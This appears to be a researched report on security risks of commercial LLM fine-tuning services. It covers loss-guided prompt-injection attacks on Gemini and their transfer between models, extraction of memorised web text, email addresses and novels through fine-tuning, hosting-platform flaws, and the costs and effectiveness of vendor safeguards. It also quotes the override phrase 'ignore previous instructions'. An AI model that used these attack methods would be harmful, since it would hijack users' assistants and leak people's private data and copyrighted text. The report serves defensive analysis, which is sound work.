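Using the reported loss gave the attack a real advantage over using random scores, though a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest. The success rate was 20.7 percentage points higher on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 21.5 points higher on Gemini 1.5 Flash, or about eight more successes out of 40 on each. The attack succeeded 1.3 times as often on one model and 1.5 times as often on the other.

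On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the success rate of the attack guided by the loss kept rising as the search continued, while that of the random-score run hardly changed. This also suggests that the attack worked better because it used the loss.

The numbers are still uncertain. The standard deviations in the table's two search conditions are about four points, but they only measure how much the score varied when the team retested the same injections. Another 40 injections might give a different gap. The gap was nearly the same on two models, which is reassuring, although the team used the same 40 injections on both.

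The random-score run can also stand in for an attacker without fine-tuning access, because it only requires sending text and reading replies. But it's a crude attack, and a better text-only attacker could have another language model rewrite failed injections in ordinary English. Google tried one such method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and *Gemini 2.5* describes its success rates against Gemini 1.5 Flash as already very high. Google's test used an email that tried to make Gemini send the user's secrets to an attacker, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a skilled attacker with text-only access could close some of the 21-point gap.

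The gap could also be wider than 21 points. The team used a very basic search program, and someone with a better one might get more out of the same reported losses. Any other attack that needs a loss could get it from the same source.

#### Tailored injections

Google had earlier reported much weaker results for automated injections. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's testers had internal access to Gemini 1.5 and used 15 million queries, but their injections succeeded at most 9% of the time. The testers were looking for universal text that would work in many situations, which is harder than tailoring each injection to one situation, as Labunets's team did.

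Tailoring an injection requires knowledge that an attacker may not have. The study's program optimised each injection for the assistant's instructions and the user's exact question, and the team tested it with the same instructions and question. A real attacker who plants text in an email has to guess both. "Summarize my latest email" is fairly easy to guess, but a company's confidential instructions to its assistant may not be. The published results don't show how quickly the success rate falls when the guess is wrong, but 82% and 65% are probably too high for most attacks in practice.

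### Time, money and the injections that failed

The attacks cost less than $10 in total. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning Gemini through this service at the time, so the team paid only for the replies they needed for scoring. That came to about 18 cents per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and two cents on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The attack was slow, however. Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs. A job lasted about 10 minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 40 minutes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so each injection took about 15 hours on the former and 60 hours on the latter. Running all 40 injections on Gemini 1.5 Flash one after another would take 100 days. The team could run jobs in parallel, but this became less efficient within a single account. A 60-hour wait wouldn't deter an attacker who wants one good injection to send to thousands of people, but it would be a nuisance for one who needs a new injection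 for every victim.

The attack's success also depended on what the injection was for. It did worst when the planted instruction tried to send the user to a phishing page, succeeding about 20% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 10% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team thinks Google had trained the models to resist phishing. For false claims about code, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro but 40% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which seems to be better at reading code. In every other category, the success rate was above 60% on both models.

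So the attack was weakest where the harm was easiest to recognise. A request to reset a password on a strange website looks suspicious in almost any document. A request for a false summary doesn't, and a model can't easily learn to refuse it because people sometimes want a summary with a particular slant.

The benchmark measured Gemini's written answers, so the study shows only that the loss helps an attacker control what a model writes. The benchmark didn't test whether an assistant would use its tools to send emails or move money, and the team didn't use the injections on real victims. It's reasonable to expect some of the effect to carry over to tool use, since a model also calls a tool by producing text, but how much is unknown.

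### Injections moved to other models

Attackers may want to target a model they can't fine-tune, perhaps because it's too new. Labunets and colleagues therefore took the injections they had developed on one Gemini model and tried them on others.

| Developed on | Tried on | Unmodified | Random scores | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
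| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

The right-hand column supports the team's emphasis on how well the injections transferred, but injections from the random-score runs transferred almost as well. Using the training loss instead of random scores added about 11 points when the team moved injections from Gemini 1.0 Pro to the 1.5 models, and five points or less in the other four rows.

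On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the test, the loss gave little or no advantage. The differences of 4.0 and 3.5 points are about as large as the variation between repeated scorings. When the team minimized the randomness in the model's replies, the injections developed on Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 90% of the time with either kind of score.

Much of the advantage that attackers gain from the loss therefore seems specific to the model they measure. If this holds for newer models, a vendor that offers only its old models for fine-tuning gives attackers less help against its new ones. A vendor that offers a more recent model, as Google does with Gemini 3.5 Flash, has more reason to worry about the loss it reports for that model.

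Gemini 2.0 Flash was easier to attack than its predecessor even with unmodified injections, nearly half of which worked. The team suggests that this is because the model is better at following instructions in general, including planted ones. *Gemini 2.5*, which reports Google's own tests, concludes that the 2.0 models are becoming more resilient to some kinds of injection, but also reports that the success rate of Tree of Attacks with Pruning rose by 16.2% from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash. That method uses natural language, such as role-playing, so the increase is compatible with the team's explanation.

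### Google's fix

Google changed two settings in early April 2025, after the team had reported the attack privately. It set a minimum learning rate, so customers can no longer choose one close to zero. Google described this to the team, somewhat confusingly, as "capping the learning rate to a value that would rule out small perturbations". It also set a minimum batch size of 4, so that customers could no longer train on one example at a time.

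The minimum learning rate forces the job to change the model as it runs, so the attacker can't fairly compare a loss from late in the job with an earlier one. Only the first loss measures the base model. This leaves the attacker with one clean measurement per job instead of hundreds, and a job could take several minutes just to start.

The minimum batch size blurs each measurement. Take the four losses from the "quick brown fox" test, rounded to 16, 42, 57 and 76. With a batch size of 1, the customer sees all four numbers and knows that one text did far better than the rest. With a batch size of 4, the customer sees only their average:

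$\frac{16 + 42 + 57 + 76}{4} = 47.75$

Four mediocre texts with losses of 40, 45, 50 and 56 have the same average loss as the first batch, so the attacker can't tell that that batch contained an excellent text.

An average still contains some information. If the loss on one of four texts falls by 8 and the others stay the same, the average falls by 2. But when the attacker tries four new texts at once, the other three can easily hide a change of that size, and so can the unknown $K(x)$. The fix should therefore make the attack slower and less reliable.

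Google says attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". Nobody seems to have published an independent test of this claim. Labunets and colleagues doubted that limiting training settings could be a general solution, mainly because honest customers need those settings too.

The team also says that Google couldn't have distinguished the attack jobs from honest ones. That seems too strong in one respect, because an honest customer has almost no reason to run a job whose learning rate is too low to train anything, let alone 90 in a row. The minimum learning rate rejects these jobs without anyone inspecting the data, and it probably affects ordinary customers little if Google has set it low enough.

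The repair didn't protect a working service for long, since Google withdrew the Gemini API's last tunable model within two months.

### Other vendors' settings in April 2025

The attack doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Gemini. It needs a service that reports the loss, accepts a very low learning rate, and lets the customer work out which example each loss belongs to. Labunets and colleagues compared four services on these points in April 2025. Their figures are now history:

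| Service | Lowest learning-rate setting | Smallest batch |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | $10^{-3}$ ($10^{-45}$ before the fix) | 4 (1 before the fix) |
| Google, Vertex AI | $10^{-45}$ | Automatic |
| OpenAI | $10^{-5}$ ($10^{-31}$ before January 2025) | 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude 3 Haiku | $10^{-1}$ | Automatic |

The learning rates in the table aren't on a common scale. OpenAI's setting, for example, multiplies a hidden learning rate that OpenAI chooses. The same number can therefore mean very different amounts of training on two services, so we can't use the table to judge which service was safest. Bedrock's limit looks strict, though. If its setting is also a multiplier, a customer could reduce the normal learning rate to a tenth but no further, which would probably still train the model noticeably.

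OpenAI introduced its minimum around January 2025, while the team was running its attack on GPT-4 models with much lower values. The team doesn't know why OpenAI made the change, but it wasn't in response to a report from them, because they hadn't yet prepared one. OpenAI may have noticed the unusual fine-tuning jobs, found the problem itself, or just tidied up the range of values it accepted. The new minimum was still 2,000 times lower than 0.02, the bottom of the range that Microsoft suggests for fine-tuning on its platform, and customers could still use a batch size of 1, so it's unclear how much protection the change gave. The study contains no success rates for OpenAI's models.

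The figure for Vertex AI was already uncertain when the team published it. They couldn't recheck the service in April 2025 because of access errors, so they didn't know whether Google had extended the fix to it. This matters more now because Vertex AI, under its new name, is the only place where Google still lets customers fine-tune Gemini.

Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, lists three training settings for that platform in its August 2026 copy: the number of epochs, the adapter size, and a multiplier for the learning rate. Customers can't set the batch size, so they can't ask for batches of one example. The page doesn't give the batch size Google uses or a minimum for the multiplier, and Google may enforce limits it doesn't document. Google Cloud still documents a loss for each training step, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

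The team's comparison leaves out Microsoft's service, which also reports the loss at every step and lets customers choose the batch size. When the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the study in 2025, the reviewers noted that the team had demonstrated the attack on only one service and nobody knew which others were vulnerable. The team agreed and encouraged others to find out. There still doesn't seem to be a published test of the attack on Microsoft's, OpenAI's or Amazon's service, or on any Gemini model that customers can fine-tune today.

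## Extraction of training data and models through fine-tuning

A customer can also use a fine-tuning service to recover text that the base model memorised. The attacker trains a private version that outputs memorised text more readily than the original, then prompts it for the text. This doesn't require the training loss. The attack also works with ordinary settings, so the limits that Google put on learning rates and batch sizes in April 2025 do little to stop it.

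Researchers have used fine-tuning to recover web pages, email addresses and long passages of novels from closed models. A fine-tuned model reproduces far more training data than the original model does when simply asked for it. Fine-tuning's advantage over a clever prompt is smaller, and few studies have measured it.

### Why chat models rarely recite what they memorised

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. If a passage appears many times in that text, the model may learn to predict it well enough to reproduce it word for word, whether or not its weights count as storing a copy. The weights don't contain the passage in any readable form, and OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

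*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts a piece of training data as memorised if someone who can't see that data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it. The output must match the data exactly for at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, so knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't count. On this definition, researchers can show that a model memorised a passage but can't show that it didn't, because somebody may later find a prompt that extracts it.

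After pre-training, the company trains the model to hold conversations and follow the company's policies, which may include refusing to recite training data. Researchers call this alignment. A model that has only been pre-trained will try to continue a news article when given its opening, because pre-training rewards continuing text. A chat model is more likely to treat the opening as a message and reply to it.

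Alignment seems to hide memorised text without erasing it. Nasr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo short, random snippets of Wikipedia, and only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to memorised passages. For a related model that OpenAI hadn't trained for conversation, the figure was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so the comparison isn't perfect, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is unlikely to have memorised so much less.

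Fine-tuning can undo this restraint because it changes the model's behaviour again. The model has already memorised the text, so the attacker only needs to make it continue text as it did before it became a chatbot. That takes far less training than the memorisation did. *Retracing the Past* (2025) also proposes fine-tuning a chat model to weaken its alignment before trying to extract data from it.

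### Web text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked ChatGPT with prompts alone. They found a kind of prompt that makes the chatbot stop doing its task and output unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. The 2025 version of the study adds fine-tuning.

Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to continue text instead of answering it. They made two training files of 1,000 passages each, one with ordinary text from a public collection and the other with text they had already extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo with prompts. Training cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4, which the team could fine-tune only because OpenAI gave them special access. They then gave each model 1,000 snippets to continue.

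OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the team needed another way to check that the output was memorised. They merged four of the largest public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte index and searched it for exact matches of 50 tokens (about 38 words), excluding passages from the fine-tuning file. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a passage that long by coincidence, though a match doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on that particular web page. The method probably undercounts memorised text because it misses near-matches and text outside the index.

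The table gives the share of each model's output that belonged to a memorised passage:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Tuned on ordinary passages | Tuned on passages already extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The paper reports a 210-fold increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo in one place and an increase of over 900-fold in another. The difference seems to come from the starting figure, which was 0.08% in one run and 0.02% in another. The ratio isn't very informative when the starting figure is so close to zero, so it's more useful to know that about a sixth of the tuned model's output was memorised text.

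Fine-tuning may not have recovered all the memorised text. The base version of Llama 2, which Meta didn't train for chat, reproduced memorised text in 4.11% of its output, nearly three times the highest rate from a fine-tuned chat version.

An attacker usually wants specific content, such as a certain document. To test whether an attacker could get it, the team gave the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo the beginning of a passage and checked whether it wrote the next 50 tokens exactly. It did so for more than 75% of the passages that the team already knew the model had memorised. For extracts from published books, the figure was about 4%, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data. A fine-tuned GPT-4 recovered more, including parts of several *New York Times* articles.

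The team attacked versions of these models from late 2023 and early 2024. Microsoft's May 2026 list of models for supervised fine-tuning included neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor the original GPT-4. Llama 2 has open weights, so anyone with a copy can still run the experiment.

### Email addresses and other personal data

*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an attacker can use a few known records to recover other people's. The attacker fine-tunes the model on perhaps 10 real pairs from its training data, such as names and email addresses, then asks it for other people's addresses. The known pairs might come from an earlier leak or from a public dataset that the vendor probably used.

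The team's explanation differs from Nasr's. They argue that models partly forget personal details as they learn other things, and that fine-tuning can bring the details back. They tested this on GPT-2, an old open-weight model with no chat training, so alignment can't explain the GPT-2 results. The model's internal activity largely preserved the patterns linking names to addresses, except in the last layer. Training on a few name-address pairs rebuilt the patterns in that layer for other pairs of the same kind. The model may therefore not have fully forgotten these details.

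On GPT-2, the attack recovered about 10 times as many personal details as the team could get from the model without it. The success rate varied greatly with the kind of data:

- up to 35.19% of email addresses from the archive of Enron, an American energy company
- 6.16% of locations from cases at the European Court of Human Rights
- 2.08% of social security numbers from a privacy dataset

The team then tried two commercial fine-tuning services. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples through OpenAI's service and reported recovering nearly 70% of the email addresses they tested. They also attacked a small Llama 2 model on Microsoft's Azure platform. They put the cost of an attack at under $20 and called the existing services "totally unprotected". OpenAI acknowledged the findings.

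The team checked the recovered details against the true records, but the model may have guessed some of the correct email addresses rather than memorised them. Many companies build addresses from employees' names, and 10 examples may be enough to teach a model the pattern. Nobody can work out a social security number from a name, which may be one reason the rate for those was so much lower. An attacker can therefore get many correct addresses from a fine-tuned model, but the 70% figure isn't a good estimate of how many GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised.

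Fine-tuning a model on the particular kind of record being sought seems to matter a great deal. When Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 simply to continue text, the models rarely produced contact details. An automated search found four phone numbers or email addresses in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output and two in GPT-4's. Of the 15,309 texts they examined from the prompting attack, 9.5% contained at least one phone number or email address, so prompting worked better for harvesting contact details at random.

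### Copyrighted books

The strongest evidence from recent models comes from novels and popular non-fiction. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a company might do for a writing assistant. They trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the vendors' own services with default settings, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, through Tinker. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, and never tested a model on a book from its own fine-tuning data.

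The team divided each test book into passages of 300 to 500 words, gave the model a summary of each passage, and collected 100 attempts. They measured coverage, the share of the book's words that appeared in a matching run of at least five words in any attempt. They excluded phrases already in the summary.

Untuned GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average, with no matching run longer than 26 words. When the three models were fine-tuned on one author's novels and tested on another book by the same author, they reproduced 35% on average. When they were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on books by 32 other authors, the average was 49%. This figure may be higher because those books included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and the models reproduced more of popular books. The longest matching runs exceeded 460 words.

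Average coverage overstates how complete the copying was. In the Murakami experiment, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and some runs that short are phrases any novelist might write. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 words or more, which is roughly 3% of an average book. The results also combine 100 attempts per passage, so a user who asked once would get less.

Some books were extracted almost in full. GPT-4o's outputs reproduced 92% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and 69% of the book appeared in runs of 50 words or more.

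#### Whether the text was really memorised

Several checks support the conclusion that the models had memorized the text before fine-tuning. The Murakami novels don't contain *Coraline*, so the fine-tuning file can't have supplied it. The summaries were unusually detailed, about half as long as the original passages, and kept the events in order, but summaries that shared more words with the original didn't lead to noticeably more copying. The team also ran controls to measure how much text would match by chance and found much less.

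Another experiment tested what kind of fine-tuning data was needed. The team trained the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models recited about as much as they did after training on Murakami. Training on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because the pre-training data probably included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. Fine-tuning on text from pre-training would then restore the models' ability to recall such text.

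Llama 3.1 405B shows the effect of alignment most clearly because Meta published the model both before and after that training. The pre-trained model reproduced up to 92% of a test book and produced a continuous run of 2,680 words. The chat version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%. After the team fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami's writing, that range rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The fine-tuned model also reproduced much of two French novels, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

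The source of the books is less certain. Liu and colleagues found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two well-known pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. They also searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages the models produced. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation. Many of the passages were evidently on the web in some form, so the models needn't have learned them from pirated copies.

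#### Who could use this, and on which models

The method is poorly suited to stealing a book because the team needed the book's text to create the summaries, which they did by giving the original passages to GPT-4o. Someone with only an ordinary plot synopsis would probably recover less, though the study doesn't show how much.

Honest customers may have more reason to worry. The fine-tuned models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one the summary described, as in 40% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 matching words. A company that trains a writing assistant on one author could therefore publish another author's sentences without knowing it.

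OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can train GPT-4o until January 2027, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.1 can't be recalled because their weights are open. Liu and colleagues didn't test the newer models on Google's tuning service, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Replacing an old model may not help much if the new one was trained on the same books. The three models in the study came from different companies, yet when one had memorised a book well, the others nearly always had too.

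### How much fine-tuning adds to prompting

We need to compare fine-tuning with the best attack that uses prompts alone to judge how much a fine-tuning service helps an attacker. Most of the large ratios in these studies instead come from comparing it with a plain request, which an aligned model is trained to handle safely.

Nasr and colleagues come closest to the right comparison. With their prompting attack, about 3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's output was memorised text. Fine-tuning on ordinary passages raised this to 4.27%, only about one and a half times as much. Fine-tuning on passages extracted with the prompting attack gave 5.9 times as much as that attack alone, but someone starting from nothing would have to use both methods to get this result.

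Prompting alone was also enough to cause serious leaks. The team extracted 27,171 different memorised passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo with $200 of queries.

The case for blaming the fine-tuning service is stronger with GPT-4. The prompting attack didn't work on it, but after fine-tuning on ordinary passages, 4.8% of its output was memorised text. OpenAI has also blocked the prompt that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning let attackers extract training data when the best-known prompt failed, though another prompt might have worked. The team tried only prompting on Gemini 1.5 Pro and recovered text from 23 documents, so there is no fine-tuning result to compare.

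Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two kinds of prompt for extracting personal data from GPT-2. One kind gave the model the text that came just before the personal detail in the training data, and the other included several examples of the task. Fine-tuning recovered two to 16 times as much personal data as the prompts did. They report that fine-tuning also recovered significantly more from GPT-3.5 Turbo than existing prompting methods did. Pelrine's team reported no baseline for GPT-4.

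In their study of books, Liu and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with untuned GPT-4o given the same summaries. Coverage across all 81 books rose from 7.4% to about 44%, but the first figure is for GPT-4o alone and the second averages three models. They made only a preliminary check of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 without fine-tuning. They also cite Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted books from closed models in 2026 by giving them some of the text and getting around their refusals. The study doesn't compare fine-tuning with that method, so its results don't show whether the method would have recovered more or less of the same books.

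Fine-tuning clearly defeats the restraint that vendors train into their models, and it may matter most when prompts no longer work. The evidence doesn't support attributing a 210-fold increase to the fine-tuning service.

### A customer's own training data

A fine-tuned model may also leak the customer's own training data. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on letters to patients and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. If the model memorised the letters, a visitor might get it to recite them without needing an account with the vendor. The leak would harm the clinic and its patients even if the base model had memorised nothing.

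Nasr and colleagues checked whether their fine-tuned models reproduced text from the fine-tuning file. The models trained on ordinary passages did so very rarely, and those trained on already extracted passages never did.

These results are only mildly reassuring. The team wasn't trying to recover the file, and their prompts were unrelated to it. They also counted only matches of 50 tokens, so they would have missed a short leak such as a patient's name next to a diagnosis. A customer that runs many epochs on a small file takes a greater risk than these results suggest, because that kind of training leads a model to memorise its examples.

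### Flaws in the hosting platform

A flaw in a platform may let an attacker copy a private model without needing to query it. The Hacker News reported in November 2024 that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found two such flaws in Google's Vertex AI.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how two flaws worked. One concerned custom training jobs, which run the customer's code under an account managed by Google. That account had far more permissions than it needed, so an employee allowed to start a job could also read data the company meant to keep from them. The other flaw allowed a malicious model to copy every other model deployed in the same project. A company might download such a model from a public site and deploy it without knowing it was malicious.

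The stolen files included the adapters that hold a customer's fine-tuning. Unit 42 warns that a thief could use them to replicate the customer's work. This would be harder with a closed model, because an adapter is of little use without the base model's weights, which Unit 42 doesn't report obtaining.

Unit 42 tested the attack in its own project and didn't show that it could reach another customer's models. Google has fixed both flaws.

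Researchers have crossed that boundary on other platforms. The security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, a service that hosts and fine-tunes models, and got access to a queue of many customers' requests. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, an attacker could have read or changed other customers' prompts and replies, and queried their private models. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised. Wiz also reached other customers' models and datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* reports a third case, at the software company SAP.

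Services that run models uploaded by users are exposed because a model file can contain code, which may run along with the model. A fine-tuning service that accepts only text examples and a few settings gives attackers fewer options.

A later flaw in Google's software did let one customer attack another, though it affected uploads of finished models to Vertex AI, not fine-tuning jobs. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that the software sent uploads to a storage area with a predictable name and didn't check who owned that area. An attacker could create the storage area first, receive the victim's model, and replace it with a malicious one. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

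### Why memorisation has no ordinary patch

Google fixed the upload flaw with two small code changes. It first added random characters to the storage area's name, then, about six weeks after Unit 42's report, added a check on who owned the storage area. Engineers could find the faulty lines, correct them and test whether the attack still worked. Honest customers had to install the new version but lost no features they wanted.

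Some platform weaknesses are harder to classify. After Unit 42 reported that an attacker could misuse AI agents on Vertex AI, Google revised its documentation to explain how the platform uses accounts and other resources. Even in that case, though, an engineer can change an account's permissions.

A memorised passage is spread across weights that the model also uses for everything else, so the vendor can't remove it by correcting a line of code. The vendor may not even know that the model memorised it. Training a new model without the passage would remove it, but that is very expensive for one leak. Blocking a prompt that extracts the passage, as OpenAI did with the one Nasr's team found, is cheaper, but the passage stays in the model and another attacker could extract it with a different prompt.

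Fine-tuning makes this harder because the restraint is a learned behaviour, and customers pay to change the model's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues expect their fine-tuning attack to be difficult to stop without significant changes to the service. Liu and colleagues doubt that better filters or stronger alignment will solve the problem while copyrighted books remain in the training data. Google's filter did stop some recitation in their tests, even after fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice naming the book it had been about to quote.

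## Which safeguards work and what they cost customers

A vendor can act against misuse at every stage of a fine-tuning job, from admitting the customer to monitoring how they use the finished model. Minimum training settings protect well against one harm, attackers using the reported loss to write prompt injections, and they seem to inconvenience honest customers little. The best-documented audit of finished jobs catches about half of the attempts to remove a model's safeguards. There is much less evidence on how to prevent data extraction.

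### Identity checks and access tiers

Identity checks could deter all three harms, because an attacker who has proved their identity risks more than a closed account. The checks should help most against attacks that need many fine-tuning jobs. According to Labunets and colleagues, most vendors let anyone sign up as a developer, and an attacker could scale up the Gemini attack by using several Google accounts with free trial credits. If Google verified each customer, extra accounts would be harder to get.

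The evidence that access tiers work is indirect. Nasr's team needed special access from OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4 for their study of data extraction, so an ordinary customer couldn't have run the same experiment at the time. This suggests that restricting access can keep an attack out of most people's reach. It's less clear that a vendor can tell an attacker from an honest applicant, since an attacker with a registered company might pass the check.

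The access tiers that vendors document today don't test for this. Microsoft offers GPT-5 fine-tuning by invitation, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* bases its timetable on customers' past use.

The burden of identity checks falls on the people a vendor turns away. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters says that a prompt isn't enough for a consistent personality, even with retrieval (supplying the model with relevant documents at each request). The thread is about the end of OpenAI's service, but an applicant who fails an identity check would have the same problem. Hobbyists and students would probably fail more often than companies.

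### Screening the uploaded data

Screening mainly addresses safeguard removal. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), the vendor usually runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over the training file and rejects the file if the classifier flags too much of it. This stops an attacker who uploads openly harmful examples. Labunets and colleagues say it also catches well-known injection phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

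Checks that judge each sample alone may not stop a more careful attacker. Davies and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that such checks are limited in principle.

Screening is less effective against the other two harms. A file for the loss attack can consist of ordinary documents with an ordinary-looking sentence planted in each. Files for data extraction can look just as harmless, and screening for copyrighted text wouldn't catch a file of out-of-copyright novels.

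Screening training files gives honest customers less privacy, and a few of them will have a harmless file rejected. For example, a company that trains a spam filter has to upload spam, which may be mistaken for misuse. Still, screening that stops the crudest attacks is cheap to run, and most customers will never notice it.

### Limits on training settings

Limits on settings address only the use of reported loss to improve prompt injections, because data extraction and safeguard removal work with settings that an honest customer might choose.

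In April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate and a minimum batch size of 4, which leave an attacker with fewer and less precise measurements of the base model. Labunets and colleagues, who had reported the attack, thought this general approach was "unlikely to work since such measures reduce utility for benign developers". They object to the minimum learning rate because they think it would make the API too much less useful for honest customers, not because the attack would survive it.

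They give two reasons. The recommended learning rate depends on the size of the dataset, so some customers need a lower one than others, and small learning rates often make training more stable. They also argue that fine-tuning is expensive to provide, so a loss of usefulness could be "devastating to the economics of hosting such an interface".

#### How low honest customers go

The two reasons are sound, but they concern learning rates that somebody would train with. The team showed that the attack was possible with learning rates between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-45}$. Computers commonly store weights in a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, so a training step that adds $10^{-30}$ to a weight of 0.01 leaves it at 0.01. Honest customers therefore lose nothing when a vendor forbids learning rates this small.

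Google may not have chosen its old minimum of $10^{-45}$ deliberately. The smallest positive number the 32-bit format can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so Google was probably accepting any positive number the software could represent.

The range Microsoft suggests to customers starts at 0.02. Even allowing for services' different scales, there seems to be a lot of room to set a minimum far above the attacker's settings and still below an honest customer's.

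Deciding how high to set the minimum is difficult. It must be high enough that the model drifts noticeably during the job, because the drift spoils the later measurements. A vendor could find this point with the test Labunets's team used, training on the same file at higher and higher rates until the later losses begin to change. If the change begins well below the range honest customers use, the limit will barely affect them. If it begins inside that range, the vendor has to choose between security and usefulness, as the team feared.

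In the second case, customers with small files would suffer most. They might have to train at a higher learning rate than they wanted and stop earlier, which makes it easier to overshoot and produce a model that has memorised the file.

#### Batch size and shuffling

The minimum batch size is more likely to affect ordinary jobs. Microsoft's automatic setting makes each batch 0.2% of the training file, which is less than four examples for most files under 2,000 examples. If Microsoft adopted Google's minimum of four, it would have to change its default for these customers. With 1,000 examples, the batch size would rise from two to four, and the training steps per epoch would fall from 500 to 250. Customers could make up for this by running more epochs or raising the learning rate, so the limit would inconvenience them but not prevent them from getting a good model.

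A third setting, the random seed, determines how the service shuffles the examples. In April 2025 OpenAI let customers choose the seed, while Google and Amazon always used the same one. A vendor could shuffle differently every time to make it harder to match each loss to its example, but Labunets and colleagues argue that an attacker could work around this. Honest customers would also lose a way to compare two jobs that differ in only one respect, so the change doesn't seem worthwhile.

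#### Whether the limits are worth it

The team's results give some reason to expect Google's limits to help. They simulated the search on Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models, and varied the number of candidate texts it could choose from in each round. The search worked well with 125 candidates and did not improve significantly beyond 1,000, so halving the number of measurements would barely hinder an attacker. Google's minimum learning rate restricts an attacker much more, because it cuts the clean measurements from several hundred per job to one.

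The team predicts that the limits would hurt customers' work but doesn't describe a customer whose work suffered. Customers of the Gemini API had little time to discover any problems, because Google withdrew the API's last tunable model in May 2025. On Google's remaining fine-tuning platform, customers can't choose the batch size.

OpenAI has more experience with a minimum learning rate. It introduced one around January 2025 and kept the service open to new organisations for another 16 months. Limits on settings aren't among the reasons for the closure given in the email that Sawers quotes. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's minimum was very low and a company may not give all its reasons.

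Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many jobs before April 2025 used settings below the new minimums, and how many of those trained a model that somebody later used. Until then, the limits look worthwhile, because they make a demonstrated attack much harder and the learning rates the attacker needed were useless for training.

### Coarser or delayed loss reports

A vendor could also keep all the settings and report the loss less precisely. This addresses the same harm, and the minimum batch size already reduces precision somewhat by averaging the loss over four examples. Labunets and colleagues call the loss a critical component for customers, but an honest customer wants to know whether it is falling overall, while an attacker needs to compare the loss on individual texts.

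Averaging the reported loss therefore hurts attackers more than customers. If a vendor reported one average loss per epoch instead of one loss per step, a customer on Foundry could still decide which checkpoint to use, because the platform saves one per epoch. They would lose the early warning that a job was going wrong, and might pay for the rest of an epoch when they would otherwise have cancelled the job.

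Rounding the loss is a worse option. In an ordinary job, the loss may fall from 1.4 to 0.6 over the whole run, and a customer shown only whole numbers would see no change.

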